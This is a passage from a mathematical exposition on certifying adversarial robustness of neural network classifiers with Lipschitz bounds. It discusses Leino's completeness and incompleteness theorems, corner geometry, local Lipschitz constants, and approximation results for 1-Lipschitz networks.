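- If the inputs belong to different classes, and at least one of these is i or j, the change is at most d(x) + d(x′). The line segment from x to x′ crosses B at some point a. Since d(x) ≤ ‖x − a‖ and d(x′) ≤ ‖a − x′‖, and a lies on the segment, the sum is at most ‖x − x′‖.

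At an input x of class j, the new score f′_j exceeds every other score by exactly d(x), and each of these differences has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The certifier therefore accepts x at radius ε exactly when d(x) ≥ ε, which is also the condition for robustness. So the certified and robust regions are the same, which proves the theorem. Because f′ doesn't depend on ε, it gives exact certificates at every radius.

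The argument for inputs of different classes requires the whole segment between them to lie in the input space. It isn't enough for the domain to be path-connected, meaning that a path in it joins any two points, although von Berg and colleagues state that the signed distance function is 1-Lipschitz on every such domain. A horseshoe-shaped domain whose arms are 1 apart and belong to different classes is a counterexample. Von Berg and colleagues measure distance to the nearest differently classified input in the domain, so two inputs facing each other across the gap have signed distances of 1 and −1. The function changes by 2 over a distance of 1. Images don't raise this problem, because their possible pixel values fill a cube, which contains the segment between any two of its points.

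The result also depends on which Lipschitz constant the certifier uses. Béthune and colleagues define essentially the same function f′ for several classes and show that its whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz. Applying the √2 rule for score vectors to that bound certifies a radius of only d(x)/√2, about 71% of the true distance. The certificate based on score differences gives the full radius d(x).

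The cruder certificate that adds the constants of two scores would give only d(x)/2 for f′, but a different score function makes it exact. This function scores each class by half the signed distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most ½, so any two constants add up to at most 1. At an input of class j, the lead over class i is half of d(x) plus half the distance to the region of class i. The nearest other region is d(x) away, so the smallest lead is d(x). This certificate is therefore also complete on Lipschitz functions.

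The only fact the proof uses about the hypothesis class is that it contains f′ whenever it contains f. For binary classification, this condition is close to necessary. If a single score function gives exact certificates at every radius, its absolute value divided by its Lipschitz constant must equal d(x) everywhere. Only the signed distance function, up to rescaling, has this property. If the certificates must be exact at just one radius ε, more score functions work, because the certified radius only has to reach ε at the same inputs as the true distance does.

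### What follows for well-separated data

Leino points out that the theorem implies perfect certified accuracy is possible on data where inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart. A Lipschitz score function can place the boundary midway between the classes, at least ε from every data point. By the theorem, there is then a Lipschitz score function with the same boundary that certifies every point.

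This conclusion doesn't need Theorem 2, as the earlier argument about MNIST showed. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists for separated data. They use a nearest-class rule, which assigns each input to the class whose data are closest. Its scores are based on the distance to each class's data. They describe these scores as locally Lipschitz, but such a distance has Lipschitz constant at most 1 everywhere. At a data point, the correct class leads by at least 2ε, and the lead shrinks at a rate of at most 2, so the global certificate gives a radius of ε. At other inputs, the certificate may fall short of the true distance. Perfect certified accuracy is therefore weaker than completeness, since it concerns only the data.

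Yang and colleagues also made the dataset measurements that Leino cites, using the ℓ∞ norm (the largest difference in any one pixel value). In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of differently labelled training images is 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a usual test radius of 0.031 in that norm. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest pair is 0.094 apart after excluding three of the 73,257 training images. The excluded images included a duplicate with more than one label, which no classifier can get right every time.

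These measurements don't quite settle the question for Euclidean distance. Two images that are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm are at least that far apart in Euclidean distance, but this guarantees enough separation only for radii up to 0.106, and the usual Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.141. The shortfall probably doesn't matter, because if just two of an image's 3,072 colour values differed by 0.212, the Euclidean distance would already be 0.30, more than the 0.282 that the usual radius requires.

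The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues caution that they don't imply perfect accuracy on the distribution those images came from. The nearest-class rule assumes we already know every input each class can contain, but a learner has only a sample of them.

### Existence, learning and size

Theorem 2 proves that a suitable score function exists but gives no method for finding one from data. Leino and colleagues likewise cautioned that training might not easily produce the networks their 2021 theorem describes. Béthune and colleagues observe that nobody can explicitly construct the signed distance function of the Bayes classifier, because the classifier itself is unknown.

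Statistical guarantees exist but are weak in high dimensions. Béthune and colleagues prove that a learner with enough examples can come close to the best 1-Lipschitz classifier that abstains when its score is too close to zero. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels, and the VC dimension can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. For example, any two different images made only of pure black and pure white pixels are at least 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function can label all such images in any way, with scores of ½ or −½. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such black-and-white images of that size. Real images occupy a tiny part of this space, so learning from them may take far fewer examples, but the guarantee doesn't show this.

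Training can also miss a robust function when the hypothesis class is known to contain one and a small network can represent it. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies artificial data that form clusters, and constructs a two-layer ReLU network that detects each cluster separately and achieves the best possible robustness up to a constant factor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, provably converges to a different network, which is less robust by a factor proportional to √k, where k is the number of clusters. This result concerns true robustness after ordinary training, so it doesn't show that training for certificates would fail in the same way.

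Béthune, Novello and colleagues learn signed distances directly for data with a single class in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). They train a 1-Lipschitz network to distinguish the data from artificial points that fill the surrounding space, leaving a gap of 2ε between the two. They prove that, with a suitable loss, the best possible solution gives the signed distance function. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies such networks to geometric shapes, using 20 layers of width 128 and about 330,000 parameters. For one model of a hand, the network takes up 1.4 MB and the compressed surface data 2.2 MB. Unlike image classification, this task has only two or three input dimensions, and the true distances can be computed for training.

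The required score function may also be very large. Von Berg and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of parameters for noisy data that satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that Lipschitz functions of the data rarely stray far from their average. If a classifier fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, and its inputs are on average far from the boundary, it needs roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples times the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 colour values, this product is about 150 million. The relevant dimension may be much smaller if the images lie near a lower-dimensional surface. The bound applies to the true distance from the boundary, so robustness itself requires these parameters, whether or not it is certified.

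The theorem also doesn't help much with a network that is already trained. Its proof defines f′ by the distance to the boundary, and computing that distance for a given ReLU network is the hard verification problem itself. If a program could quickly convert any ReLU network into its f′, in a form that was also quick to evaluate, we could decide whether the network was robust at an input by comparing f′ with ε, and P would equal NP. The learner therefore has to arrive at something like f′ during training, rather than train an arbitrary network and convert it afterwards.

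Completeness therefore implies nothing about networks trained without regard to the certifier. A certifier that receives h must work with h, even though f has the same boundary. Leino and colleagues instead include the certificate in the training objective, which penalizes the network for any input that the global constant fails to certify. This discourages unnecessary steepness anywhere in the network, because one steep region weakens the certificates everywhere.

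### Is the definition too easy to satisfy?

Completeness might seem almost worthless because it requires only one good score function per boundary. For example, a certifier for two classes could first check whether a score function is exactly the signed distance to its own boundary. If so, it certifies every input whose score is at least ε in absolute value. Otherwise, it always returns no. This certifier is sound and, like Lipschitz certification, complete on Lipschitz functions by Definition 2. But it would certify nothing on a network that differed even slightly from the signed distance function.

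In practice, they differ on functions that are nearly right. Suppose each score of a network is within η of the corresponding score of f′, and the network's score differences have Lipschitz constant at most 1 + κ. At an input x at distance d(x) from the original boundary, the correct class leads by at least d(x) − 2η, so the certified radius is at least (d(x) − 2η)/(1 + κ). With η = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, an input at distance 0.25 keeps a certified radius of about 0.22. A learner can therefore benefit from the theorem without finding f′ exactly.

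Networks that come this close exist. With two classes, a single score is enough, and Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues note that such approximation theorems are known only for networks with one output, so with more classes we can use a separate network for each class to approximate half the signed distance to the edge of its region, and add the constants in pairs as before. This does not settle how large the networks must be.

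Approximate existence results hold even for very crude certifiers, so they are weak evidence that a method works well in practice. Interval analysis, for example, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each unit as the input varies. Yet *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that if an ideal robust classifier exists for a set of points, some neural network matches its predictions on those points, and interval analysis can prove that network robust there.

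Exactness is a more selective test. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which piecewise-linear functions have at least one ReLU network that a given method analyses exactly. Interval analysis fails this test for some functions of a single variable. More precise methods, which approximate each ReLU unit separately, handle more of these, but even the best of them fail on functions of several variables. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. It also proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function has a ReLU network that a stronger method, which bounds units jointly, analyses exactly. For the maximum, one such network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). So letting the learner choose the network makes exact analysis of all these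 functions possible for some methods but not others.

Definition 2 is selective in the same way, and whether it holds can depend on the hypothesis class. The exact score function for the boundary of max(x₁, x₂) contains the curved piece √(x₁² + x₂²), which no piecewise-linear network can compute.

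## Why exact certification fails on piecewise-linear networks

Leino proves that no piecewise-linear score function can give exact Lipschitz certificates for the boundary of max(x₁, x₂), even at a single radius ε. Piecewise-linear networks can't compute the signed distance to this boundary, but that alone doesn't prove the result, because score functions other than the signed distance can sometimes give exact certificates at a single radius.

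### The argument at a corner

For a two-class network with score function f and exact Lipschitz constant K, the certifier accepts an input x at radius ε when |f(x)| ≥ εK. The inputs it only just accepts, where |f(x)| = εK, form a level set of the margin |f(x)|. With more classes, the certified radius of a piecewise-linear network is still a piecewise-linear function of the input, so the same argument applies.

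The level sets of a piecewise-linear function are made of flat pieces. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, prove that the linear regions of a ReLU network can be taken to be finitely many convex cells. Within one cell the score is a·x + b, and the inputs where it equals a given number form a flat piece, or fill the whole cell if the score is constant.

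The robust frontier can curve even when the decision boundary is made of straight lines. For example, the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 consists of the negative halves of the two axes, which meet at a right angle at the origin. One class fills the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, and the other fills the remaining three quadrants.

| Position of the input | Nearest boundary point | Distance to the boundary | Size of the score max(x₁, x₂) |
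|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates negative | On the nearer half-axis | Smaller of \|x₁\| and \|x₂\| | The same |
| x₁ positive, x₂ negative | (0, x₂) | x₁ | The same |
| x₁ negative, x₂ positive | (x₁, 0) | x₂ | The same |
| Both coordinates positive | (0, 0) | √(x₁² + x₂²) | Larger of x₁ and x₂ |

The simple score is exact in three of the four quadrants, including the inside of the corner. At (−2, −1), for example, the score is −1 and the distance is 1. In the positive quadrant, the corner is the nearest boundary point to every input, so the inputs at distance ε form the quarter-circle √(x₁² + x₂²) = ε. (Leino's printed proof has 0 on the right-hand side, but only the corner satisfies that equation.) A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so finitely many straight segments can't make up the quarter-circle.

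Leino then infers that the certified and robust regions differ because their frontiers do. That step needs repair, because two different frontiers can belong to the same region. By his definition, the certified frontier contains every input that the method certifies at ε but at no larger radius. Suppose a score on the real line equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond it. At ε = 1, the method certifies exactly the robust inputs, but the certified frontier includes every x ≥ 1, while the robust frontier on that side is the single point x = 1.

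If a piecewise-linear score with the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0 certified exactly the robust inputs, every point on the quarter-circle of radius ε around the corner would need a score of exactly εK. A lower score would leave a robust point uncertified, and a higher one would certify more than the true distance. The quarter-circle has infinitely many points and the network has finitely many cells, so at least two of these points share a cell. The score is affine on that cell, so it also equals εK at their midpoint, and the certifier would accept the midpoint. But the midpoint is closer than ε to the corner, so it isn't robust, and the certifier would be unsound.

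This argument works for every ε and for corners with angles other than 90 degrees, as long as one class occupies more than 180 degrees around the corner. If the boundary instead consists of both complete axes, with the two classes in alternate quadrants, each class occupies only 90-degree angles at the crossing point. The signed distance is then (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2, which a small ReLU network computes exactly. Incompleteness first appears with two-dimensional inputs. With one-dimensional inputs, a piecewise-linear boundary is a finite set of points, so the distance to it is piecewise linear and Lipschitz certification is complete.

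### The general theorem and what it implies

Leino states the result for a wider family of methods. His Definition 4 calls a certification method piecewise-linear limited if

**for every piecewise-linear f, the certified frontier of f is piecewise linear.**

By Theorem 1, no piecewise-linear limited method is complete on the class of piecewise-linear networks. The midpoint argument also proves this. If such a method were exact for the corner, its certified frontier would contain the whole quarter-circle, because soundness rules out a larger radius at any of those points. A frontier made of finitely many flat convex pieces would then also contain a chord of the quarter-circle, and the points on the chord aren't robust.

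Proposition 3 states that Lipschitz certification is piecewise-linear limited because its certified frontier is a level set of a piecewise-linear margin. Corollary 4 combines the two results to show that Lipschitz certification is incomplete on piecewise-linear networks.

The corollary matters because of Theorem 2, which proves that Lipschitz certification is complete on all Lipschitz functions. Both results use the same certifier, which relies on a single worst-case rate for the whole input space, and they differ only in the hypothesis class. Leino concludes that the method's simplicity doesn't prevent exact certificates. A loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant isn't responsible either, because the certifier in the proof uses the exact one. For max(x₁, x₂), even the product bound is exact when the network uses MinMax. Gradient-norm-preserving layers therefore fix loose bounds, but they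 don't solve this problem if their activations are piecewise linear.

This reasoning shows that changing the class of networks would remove the limit, but so would changing the method. The exponential-time certifiers mentioned earlier are exact on every piecewise-linear network. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out every fast method either. Any piecewise-linear boundary has a network in a standard form that lists the flat-sided pieces of each class's region. A certifier could recognise this form, compute the distance to each piece by routine optimisation, and return no for all other networks. It would run in polynomial time in the size of the network and satisfy Definition 2, although the list might be extremely long and ordinary training would never produce a network in this form. The limit therefore comes from combining Lipschitz certification with piecewise-linear networks, and anyone who wants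 to keep the fast Lipschitz certificate would need to change the networks.

Corollary 4 also concerns only exactness. A certifier that missed one robust input in a million would still be incomplete. A network with more linear pieces can also follow the quarter-circle more closely. Béthune and colleagues trained a piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz network with sorting activations to reproduce the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped boundary full of sharp corners. They used 160,000 pixels and stopped training when the mean absolute error fell below 1. So whether the result matters in practice depends on how far certification falls short of exact for a network of realistic size.

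### Corners in many dimensions

The loss at a right-angled corner in the plane is modest. With the simple score and ε = 1, the certifier fails to certify the part of the unit square outside the quarter-circle, even though every point there is robust. That part has an area of 1 − π/4, or about 0.21.

A sharper corner leaves more robust points uncertified. Let θ be the angle of the class inside the corner, and let the level sets on the other side run parallel to the two edges, as they do for the maximum of two linear scores with gradients of length 1. The two straight parts of the certified frontier then meet ε/sin(θ/2) from the corner, which is 1.04ε for an angle of 150 degrees, 1.41ε for a right angle and 3.86ε for 30 degrees.

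The number of dimensions matters more. Leino considers a corner where d flat facets meet at right angles, which is the boundary of the score max(x₁, …, x_d). Near this corner, the simple score refuses every input in the cube where all the coordinates lie between 0 and ε, because the largest coordinate is below ε. (His text places this cube outside the robust region, but it must mean the certified region, since much of the cube is robust.) The only inputs in the cube that are truly not robust are those closer than ε to the corner. They fill one of the 2^d equal parts into which the coordinate planes cut a ball of radius ε. Dividing the volume of that part by the volume of the cube gives the share of refusals that are correct:

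**π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^(−d)**

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. The radius ε cancels.

| Facets meeting at the corner | Share of the cube that is truly not robust | Share wrongly refused | Greatest distance of a refused input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1.41ε |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.73ε |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 2.24ε |
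| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 3.16ε |
| 20 | 0.000000025 | almost 1 | 4.47ε |

The last column is the diagonal of the cube, √d·ε. Typical inputs in the cube are also much more robust than their certified radii indicate. If ten coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and ε, the largest averages 0.91ε, which is also the average certified radius. The true distance is usually around 1.8ε.

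These figures come from a thought experiment that depends on three assumptions. The first is that the facets meet at right angles, though a trained boundary may have much blunter corners. The second is that the level sets run parallel to the facets, though a score function with more pieces can have rounder level sets. The third is that volume can stand in for certified accuracy, which counts test inputs.

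The last assumption is the most doubtful. The cube occupies only one of the 2^d orthants around the corner, or 1 in 1,024 for d = 10. Elsewhere the shortfall is smaller because only positive coordinates contribute to the distance. An input with three positive and seven negative coordinates has the same shortfall as an input at a three-dimensional corner. Inputs far from the corner can still be certified at radius ε. For example, the point (3ε, 3ε) in the plane has a certified radius of 3ε, which is large enough even though the true distance is 4.24ε. The certificate fails only for inputs that lie more than ε from the boundary but have a certified radius below ε. The calculation gives the worst case at a corner without estimating how many images lie near one.

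### Does a local Lipschitz constant help?

The certifier described so far uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. It could instead use the local Lipschitz constant K_ε(x), the steepest slope between any two inputs within ε of x, and accept x when the margin is at least ε·K_ε(x). This is sound because an attacker limited to distance ε can only reach inputs within ε of x. On a fixed network, the local certificate can accept more inputs than the global one, as it did for the earlier function h.

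Using local Lipschitz constants gains nothing for max(x₁, x₂), because they equal the global constant of 1 everywhere. But the learner may choose another score function, and local constants allow function shapes that a global constant does not.

On a piecewise-linear network, K_ε(x) is the length of the longest gradient among the linear regions that the ε-ball around x reaches. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves a general version for functions with kinks, and *LipBaB* (2021) points out that the calculation can ignore the kinks. The local constant therefore takes only finitely many values, but it can switch between them along a curve. Suppose the score is steep only inside a square. The inputs whose ε-balls reach that square form a larger square with rounded corners, and K_ε(x) jumps at the larger square's edge. The certified frontier can follow this edge,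 so local certification with exact constants is not piecewise-linear limited, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it.

The rounded corners have radius ε, like the robust frontier. But making the score steeper throughout the negative quadrant doesn't help at (0.6, 0.8) with ε = 1. Suppose the score is 10·max(x₁, x₂) in that quadrant and max(x₁, x₂) elsewhere. The local constant then drops from 10 to 1 exactly where the ball stops reaching the other class. At (0.6, 0.8), the distance to the corner is 1 and the local constant is 1, but the score is only 0.8, so the input isn't certified.

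Leino proves in Theorem 5 that local certification is also incomplete on piecewise-linear networks, even with exact local constants. His proof has two cases, depending on whether the local constant is the same at all inputs at distance ε from the boundary.

If the local constant is the same everywhere on the frontier, he equates it with the global constant and applies Corollary 4. But the two may differ, because the network may be steeper far from the frontier. If the local constant varies, he chooses two frontier points with different constants that are arbitrarily close together, but such a pair may not exist. For the corner boundary, the robust frontier has one piece on each side, and the local constant could be 1 along one piece and 2 along the other. Applying the cases only to the quarter-circle, which is a single connected curve, avoids both problems.

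Suppose first that the local constant has the same value k all along the quarter-circle. Exact certification then requires a score of εk at every point on it. Two of these points must share a cell of the network, and we can choose them as close together as we like, since any short arc also has infinitely many points. The score at their midpoint is also εk, but the midpoint is closer than ε to the corner, where the score is 0. The score must therefore rise at an average rate above k between the corner and the midpoint. The corner and the midpoint both lie within ε of a point on the arc, so the local constant at that point must exceed k, which contradicts the assumption.

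Suppose the local constant varies along the quarter-circle. It takes finitely many values and the curve is connected, so it must jump somewhere. On either side of the jump, we can choose points x₁ and x₂ arbitrarily close together with K_ε(x₁) = K_ε(x₂) + δ for some fixed δ > 0. Soundness limits the score at x₂ to ε·K_ε(x₂), and the score at x₁ can be higher by at most K·‖x₁ − x₂‖, where K is the global constant. When the points are less than εδ/K apart, the score at x₁ is therefore below ε·K_ε(x₂) + εδ = ε·K_ε(x₁). The certifier does not certify x₁, even though x₁ is exactly ε from the boundary.

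For example, suppose ε = 1, the local constants are 1 and 1.1, and the global constant is 1.1. If the points are 0.05 apart, the score is at most 1 at x₂ and at most 1.055 at x₁. The certified radius at x₁ is then at most 1.055/1.1, or about 0.96.

A shorter proof needs no cases. For the certificate to be exact at a point x on the quarter-circle, the score must rise from 0 at the corner to ε·K_ε(x) at x. The distance is ε and the slope can't exceed K_ε(x), so the score must rise at the full rate all the way. The gradient along this radius must therefore have length K_ε(x) and point directly away from the corner. This direction is different for each of the infinitely many points on the quarter-circle, but a piecewise-linear function has only finitely many gradients.

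This also explains why a network's certificates can be loose even when its gradients have constant length. At a corner, the gradient can have full length but point in the wrong direction. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has gradients of length 1 but rises at a rate of only 0.71 along the diagonal.

### What local bounds achieve in practice

Theorem 5 gives the certifier exact local constants, which are hard to compute. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* finds them in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms by mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can take exponential time. Stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) computes upper bounds with a local version of the semidefinite method. This version first identifies the ReLU units that stay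 on or stay off throughout the region around the input. The slopes of these units are known exactly, whereas a global bound must allow every unit's slope to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A faster version of this idea can be used during training. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to units with constant output near the input, then multiply the spectral norms as usual. For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product bound is 2. At x = 3 with ε = 1, the second unit is always off, and deleting it leaves a bound of 1, which is exact. Huang and colleagues also cap each activation at a learned level so that more units have constant outputs.

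On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, or about 0.141, Huang and colleagues' best network reached a certified accuracy of 60.7%, while two comparable networks trained with global bounds reached 58.4% and 59.2%. The advantage depended largely on using the local bound during training. When they applied the local bound to a ReLU network that others had trained with a global bound, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%, while training the same architecture with the local bound gave 54.3%. The certifier has to recompute the local bound for each input, which took an average of 137 steps of the power method for one layer. But it can skip images that the global bound already certifies or on which an attack succeeds, which left only 13.8% of the test images for that network.

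These gains don't conflict with Theorem 5, since nobody expected the certificates to be exact. Much of the improvement may come from deleting inactive units, which can reduce the gap between the computed bound and the true constant (the first inequality). The method probably can't use the curved edges of the exact local constant. Huang and colleagues decide which units are constant by computing an interval for each unit's input, and the ends of these intervals are piecewise-linear functions of x. The local bound therefore switches between finitely many values along flat surfaces. The simplest form of the method compares the margin with √2·ε times this bound, so its certified frontier is piecewise linear and Theorem 1 already covers it.

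## How much extra capacity a piecewise-linear network needs

No piecewise-linear network can certify a sharp corner exactly, but one with enough linear regions can come as close as we like. Leino therefore treats the limitation as a need for extra capacity, which he measures by the number of linear regions. The amount needed depends on the shape of the boundary and the design of the network, and training may use a much larger network than the task requires.

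### Rounding a corner in the plane

The score max(x₁, x₂) multiplies the input by two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and keeps the larger result. Its certificates fall short for inputs that lie between these two directions, so the remedy is to add more vectors there. Take N + 1 vectors of length 1, evenly spread from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and let

**g(x) = the largest of u_k·x for k = 0, …, N, where u_k = (cos(kπ/2N), sin(kπ/2N)).**

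Each product u_k·x has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does their maximum. The boundary also stays the same. If both coordinates are negative, every product is negative, because no u_k has a negative component. If either coordinate is positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives a positive product. Outside the positive quadrant, g equals max(x₁, x₂), which is already exact there.

Inside the positive quadrant, the true distance from x to the boundary is ‖x‖. Some u_k lies within an angle of π/(4N) of x, so g(x) is at least ‖x‖·cos(π/(4N)). The certifier therefore accepts every input in the outer class whose distance from the boundary is at least ε/cos(π/(4N)). This threshold is 1.41ε for N = 1, 1.02ε for N = 4 and 1.003ε for N = 10. Doubling N cuts the excess over ε to about a quarter.

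No piecewise-linear score function can do much better than g. Soundness requires every straight piece of the certified frontier to stay outside the circle of radius ε around the corner. A straight piece that also stays within ε/cos(π/4N) of the corner covers an angle of at most π/2N, so covering the quarter-circle takes at least N pieces, and g uses N + 1.

### Other piecewise-linear boundaries

The same idea gives nearly exact certificates for every piecewise-linear boundary. We can choose finitely many unit vectors so that every direction is within an angle θ of at least one of them, and measure the size of a displacement by its largest inner product with these vectors. This measure is at most the Euclidean length and at least cos θ times that length.

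Measured this way, the distance from an input to the boundary is piecewise linear, because the boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces. We can substitute it for the Euclidean distance d(x) in Leino's proof of Theorem 2. All three cases still work, since the new distance changes at a rate of at most 1 and never exceeds the Euclidean distance. The resulting score function makes the same predictions as the original network and certifies at least cos θ times the true distance at every input.

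Corollary 4 therefore rules out certifying 100% of the true distance, but not 99% or 99.9%. The remaining practical questions are whether a certifier can verify that the new score function has Lipschitz constant 1 and how large the network has to be.

### What the approximation theorems guarantee

*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that networks with a bounded true Lipschitz constant, including ReLU networks, can approximate any Lipschitz function. This result is of limited use for certification because finding the true constant is NP-hard. Certification requires networks whose computed bound is also small, and *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) points out that this restricts the choice of networks more severely than bounding the true constant does.

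Anil and colleagues proved the first approximation theorem for networks of this kind, covering MinMax networks with one output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For Euclidean distance, each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. If the input moves by a distance t, no unit in the first layer changes by more than t, and neither sorting nor the later matrices can increase the largest change.

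The proof combines networks by taking maxima and minima. A linear function can match the target at any two points, and two networks that satisfy the limits can run in parallel inside a larger network that outputs the maximum or minimum of their results. For a fixed point x and each other point y, the proof takes a network that matches the target at both. The maximum of finitely many of these networks equals the target at x and is nowhere below the target by more than a small error. Taking the minimum of such maxima for finitely many choices of x also keeps the result from exceeding the target by more than a small error.

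The argument fails if the limits apply to spectral norms, because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether MinMax networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and in 2026 Brau and colleagues still called the extension to spectral norms "not immediate". Most certified networks use spectral norms. Béthune and colleagues, for example, define their class of networks by Anil's row limits but train with orthogonal matrices, which they say satisfy those limits by construction. However, a 45-degree rotation is orthogonal, and the absolute values in each of its rows add up to about 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1.

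MinMax networks with spectral limits cannot compute some 1-Lipschitz functions exactly. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) gives the example of a function on the line with slope 1 up to −½, slope −1 from there to ½, and slope 1 afterwards. In a MinMax network, the first sorting step that has any effect folds the line at some point x₀. This brings x₀ − t and x₀ + t closer together by the same proportion for every t, and later layers can't move them apart again. But for large t, the function's values at these two points differ by 2t − 2, which is almost the full distance of 2t and therefore more than the network can produce.

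This proof needs inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, so it doesn't rule out good approximations on a bounded set. Prach and Lampert also tried to fit the function between −3 and 3, using networks with three layers of width 40. After 1,000 passes through the data, the MinMax network's shape still differed visibly from the function's. When they replaced MinMax with an activation that has three linear pieces, a network fitted the function well.

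ReLU networks with residual layers have stronger guarantees. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses layers of the form x − τWᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), where ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. It proves that networks of these layers can exactly compute every piecewise-linear function with one output and Lipschitz constant at most 1. In the paper's first construction, the initial weight matrix has no norm limit, so the computed Lipschitz bound may exceed 1.

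Their second construction fixes this by adding linear maps with suitable norm limits between the layers, and it needs only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs. The network carries a copy of the input from layer to layer, computes one linear piece at a time and updates a running maximum or minimum, so extra pieces make it deeper but not wider. Combined with the piecewise-linear distance above, this answers the first practical question for two classes. For any piecewise-linear boundary and any chosen fraction below 100%, there is a ReLU network with a computed bound of 1 that certifies that fraction of the true distance.

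These theorems cover only networks with one output. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual proof takes maxima and minima of functions, which are not defined for vector outputs because vectors have no natural order. Murari and colleagues extend their approximation result to several outputs, but the approximating networks may have Lipschitz constants above 1.

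A classifier can instead use a separate network for each class. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) shows that the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector can then be larger than that of each component by a factor of up to the square root of the number of outputs. With ten classes and a constant of ½ for each score, the bound for the vector is 1.58, so the √2 rule divides the margin by 2.24. Adding the constants of the two competing scores gives a divisor of 1. The missing theorem for vectors therefore matters less for classification than for tasks that use the whole output.

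Approximating a score function can also move its decision boundary. If a network's output is always within η of the signed distance function, its boundary lies within η of the original, and any inputs between the two boundaries change class. The certificates are still sound for the new boundary, but Definition 2 requires the same predictions. Exact representation avoids this when the boundary is piecewise linear.

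### Corners with many facets

At a corner where 1,024 facets meet at right angles, the score max(x₁, …, x₁₀₂₄) leaves some inputs uncertified at distances of up to 32ε. Reducing the worst case to 1.03ε by adding vectors to this single maximum is infeasible, because every direction in the positive orthant must have a vector within about 14 degrees, which takes more than 10³⁰⁰ vectors.

A tree of two-input blocks needs far less capacity. It first applies g to the pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and so on, then to pairs of the results, until one number remains. The length of a vector with many coordinates can be found in the same way, by applying Pythagoras's theorem to two numbers at a time. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 blocks in ten levels.

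Blocks on the same level use different inputs, so each level has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does the whole tree. The output is positive exactly when at least one coordinate is positive, so the boundary is unchanged. Each level multiplies the score by at least cos(π/4N), so the certifier accepts every input in the outer class that is at least ε/cos(π/4N)¹⁰ from the boundary.

| Vectors per block | Worst case with 2 facets | Worst case with 1,024 facets | Linear pieces in all blocks of the tree |
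|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41ε | 32ε | 2,046 |
| 3 | 1.08ε | 2.21ε | 3,069 |
| 5 | 1.02ε | 1.21ε | 5,115 |
| 11 | 1.003ε | 1.03ε | 11,253 |

About 11,000 linear pieces, spread over the blocks, therefore reduce the worst case from 32ε to 1.03ε. The number of pieces needed for a fixed accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of facets. But the pieces of different blocks combine, so the whole tree has more than 10³⁰⁰ linear regions. By Leino's measure of capacity, this network would be astronomically large, although a computer could run it easily.

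The tree's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but its computed bound depends on how the blocks are built. If a single matrix computes all 11 products in a block, that matrix has a spectral norm of 2.94, and the product bound over ten levels is about 49,000. Anil's row limits give a bound of 1 for one block but not for the tree. From the second level onwards, the absolute values in the row (0.71, 0.71) add up to 1.41, so the bound for the tree grows to 22.6.

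Folding space along a flat surface keeps the bound at 1. Anil and colleagues describe how to fold along any such surface with a rotation, an absolute value and another rotation. A residual layer x − 2w·ReLU(w·x), where w has length 1, makes a fold with one ReLU unit. It leaves inputs on one side of the surface w·x = 0 in place and reflects those on the other side across it.

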